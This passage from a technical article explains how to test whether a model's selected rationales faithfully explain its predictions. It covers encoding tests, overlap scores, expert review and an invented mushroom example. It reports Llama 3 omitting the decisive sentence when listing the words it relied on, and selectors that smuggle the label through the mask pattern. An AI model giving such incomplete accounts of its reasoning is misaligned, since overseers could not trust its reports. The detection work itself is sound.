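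In practice, a tester has to estimate the added information by training a classifier to predict the selector's choice, with and without the label. Puli and colleagues tried this on their four-patch images, where a colour determines which of two animals sets the label. Selecting only the relevant animal scored −0.41 on EVAL-X and −0.87 on STRIPE-X, which implies an estimate of about 0.02. If both colours and both animals are equally common, the exact value under their labelling rule is 0.22. The test still flagged the selection, but by a small margin and only because α was large. It also flagged REAL-X, which made the same selection.

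Puli and colleagues also asked Llama 3, a language model, to judge short film reviews and list every word it had relied on. Some reviews ended with "oh wait, reverse the adjectives", which switched the adjective that described the film. In more than 70% of cases, the model listed the right adjective but left out the sentence that determined which one to use. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

These tests involved only a few distinct masks, and the Llama 3 test used the five most common selections. A selector that picks 29 of 196 patches may never produce the same mask twice, so there would be no repeated masks to learn from. Grouping similar masks might help, but for large images the evaluator and the mask-only classifier are more practical for now.

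### Overlap with planted rationales and human marks

If the correct units are known, researchers can measure precision, the share of selected units that are correct, and recall, the share of correct units that the model selects. F1 combines the two. Image researchers often use intersection over union (IoU) instead, which is the area shared by the selection and the marked region divided by the total area they cover together.

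All of these measures depend on the budget, which is the share of the input the model may select. When Liu and colleagues raised the 2016 method's budget from about 10% to about 30% of the words in beer reviews rated for palate, its F1 fell from 58.7 to 41.5. Recall rose from 51.3 to 71.0, but precision fell from 68.6 to 29.3. Accuracy rose from 84.7% to 87.1%.

The size of the marked region also limits the score. These are the possible values for a model that selects 15% of an image:

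| Share of image marked | F1 of a random selection | Best possible F1 | Best possible IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 15% | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

An F1 of 0.40 could be the best possible score for a large object but a mediocre score for a small one. Reporting the random and best possible scores next to the model's F1 prevents this confusion.

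Planted rationales give the clearest test because whoever builds the dataset knows what determines the label. They can reveal that a selection is missing a control-flow feature when accuracy does not, as on the synthetic tables. But success on this test only shows that the training method can find the right units in the planted data.

Planting a bias would also test Dai and Goebel's point. For example, a builder could add a small coloured sticker to most training images of one class. If the model relies on the sticker, a faithful rationale should include it.

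Human marks such as object outlines are available for real photographs, but an outline shows where a bird is, not which part distinguishes it from other birds. Recall may be low because the head was enough to identify the bird. Precision is more useful, since it shows how much of a small selection is background. Even with high precision, a selector could signal the label through its choice of part, picking the beak for one species and the tail for another, without either containing enough evidence to identify the species.

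A segmentation network can draw the outlines instead of people. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* compares the top 15% of each explanation with outlines from one such network, SAM 2. It also reports overlap with bounding boxes and results from the "pointing game", which checks whether the highest-scoring point falls on the object. Neither can replace precision for a whole selection, because boxes include some background and the pointing game checks only one point.

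### Expert judgement

If no one has marked the evidence in the data, experts can judge whether a rationale contains enough of it, as two radiologists did for REAL-X's chest X-rays. The judgement is most useful if the experts see only the selected units, don't know which model chose them and have to name the label themselves. Mixing in random selections would show how often they guess the label correctly.

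Experts might reject a correct rationale if it contains evidence that nobody knows about yet. For example, in *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues mention a network that predicts diabetes from heart recordings, although doctors don't know which part of the signal reveals it. Experts can also approve a misleading rationale, such as one from Zheng and colleagues' disguised black box.

### A worked example

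Suppose a model identifies five equally common species of mushroom from photographs. It selects 29 of the 196 patches in each photograph, about 15%. The builder tests it on 2,000 new photographs with outlines of the mushrooms. All the figures are invented.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier on whole photographs | 94% |
| Model's own accuracy on its rationales | 91% |
| Evaluator on whole photographs | 93% |
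| Evaluator on the model's rationales | 68% |
| Evaluator on 29 random patches | 62% |
| Evaluator on 29 random patches from inside the outline | 88% |
| Selected patches that lie on the mushroom | 41% |
| Share of the photograph that the mushroom covers | 30% |
| Small classifier that reads only the mask | 83% |

1. **Accuracy.** The model loses only three points while using 15% of each photograph. On this measure alone, it looks excellent.
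2. **Evaluator.** Its accuracy on the same rationales is 23 points lower. Either the selections contain a code or the evaluator can't cope with so few patches.
3. **Checking the evaluator.** It does well on whole photographs, and it reaches 88% on 29 patches from inside the outline. It can clearly work with small selections, so its weakness doesn't explain the gap.
4. **Outlines.** About 12 of the 29 selected patches lie on the mushroom, compared with about 9 by chance. The model may have found useful background, such as the bark of a tree that one species grows on. But the evaluator could have learned that pattern too, and it does only six points better on these rationales than on random patches.
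5. **Mask.** The pattern of selected patches identifies the species 83% of the time without any pixels. Honest selections could also produce a high figure if the species differed in shape or position, but these selections mostly miss the mushroom.

The verdict is label leakage. The model may still be a good classifier, but nobody should use its rationales as explanations.

The builder then retrains the model with a predictor that learns only from random masks. The model's accuracy is now 85% and the evaluator's is 82%, but only 44% of the selected patches lie on the mushroom. This time the contents of the rationales predict the species, so the background probably contains information about the species. The builder can confirm this by pasting the mushrooms onto other backgrounds. If accuracy falls sharply, the model resembles Dai and Goebel's hospital example. Its rationales accurately show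 a bias, and the remedy is better photographs rather than a different selector.

### Symptoms and next checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Own accuracy high, evaluator's much lower | Label leakage, or an evaluator that can't handle small selections | Test the evaluator on random and marked selections of the same size |
| Both accuracies high, overlap with human marks low | A real bias in the data, or useful evidence that people didn't mark | Change the suspected feature and leave the rest alone |
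| Both accuracies low, full-input accuracy high | Budget too small, interlocking or poor gradients | Raise the budget, run FRESH and try more seeds |
| Evaluator does better on rationales than on full inputs | A poorly trained evaluator, or a selector that receives the label | Compare the evaluator with an ordinary classifier and trace the selector's inputs |
| Mask alone predicts the label, but the evaluator's accuracy is also high | Evidence in different places for different classes, possibly with some encoding | Move the evidence and see whether the selection follows it |
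| One planted unit is often missing | An omitted control-flow feature | Change only that unit and see whether the mask changes |
| Predictor much more confident than a full-input classifier | The selector leaves out contrary evidence | Add the strongest unselected evidence and compare again |
| Similar accuracy but different rationales across seeds | Correlated units that can replace one another | Group the correlated units and compare the groups selected |
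| Output changes when unselected values change under a fixed mask | The model applies the mask too late | Find the first layer that mixes units and check whether the mask comes before it |
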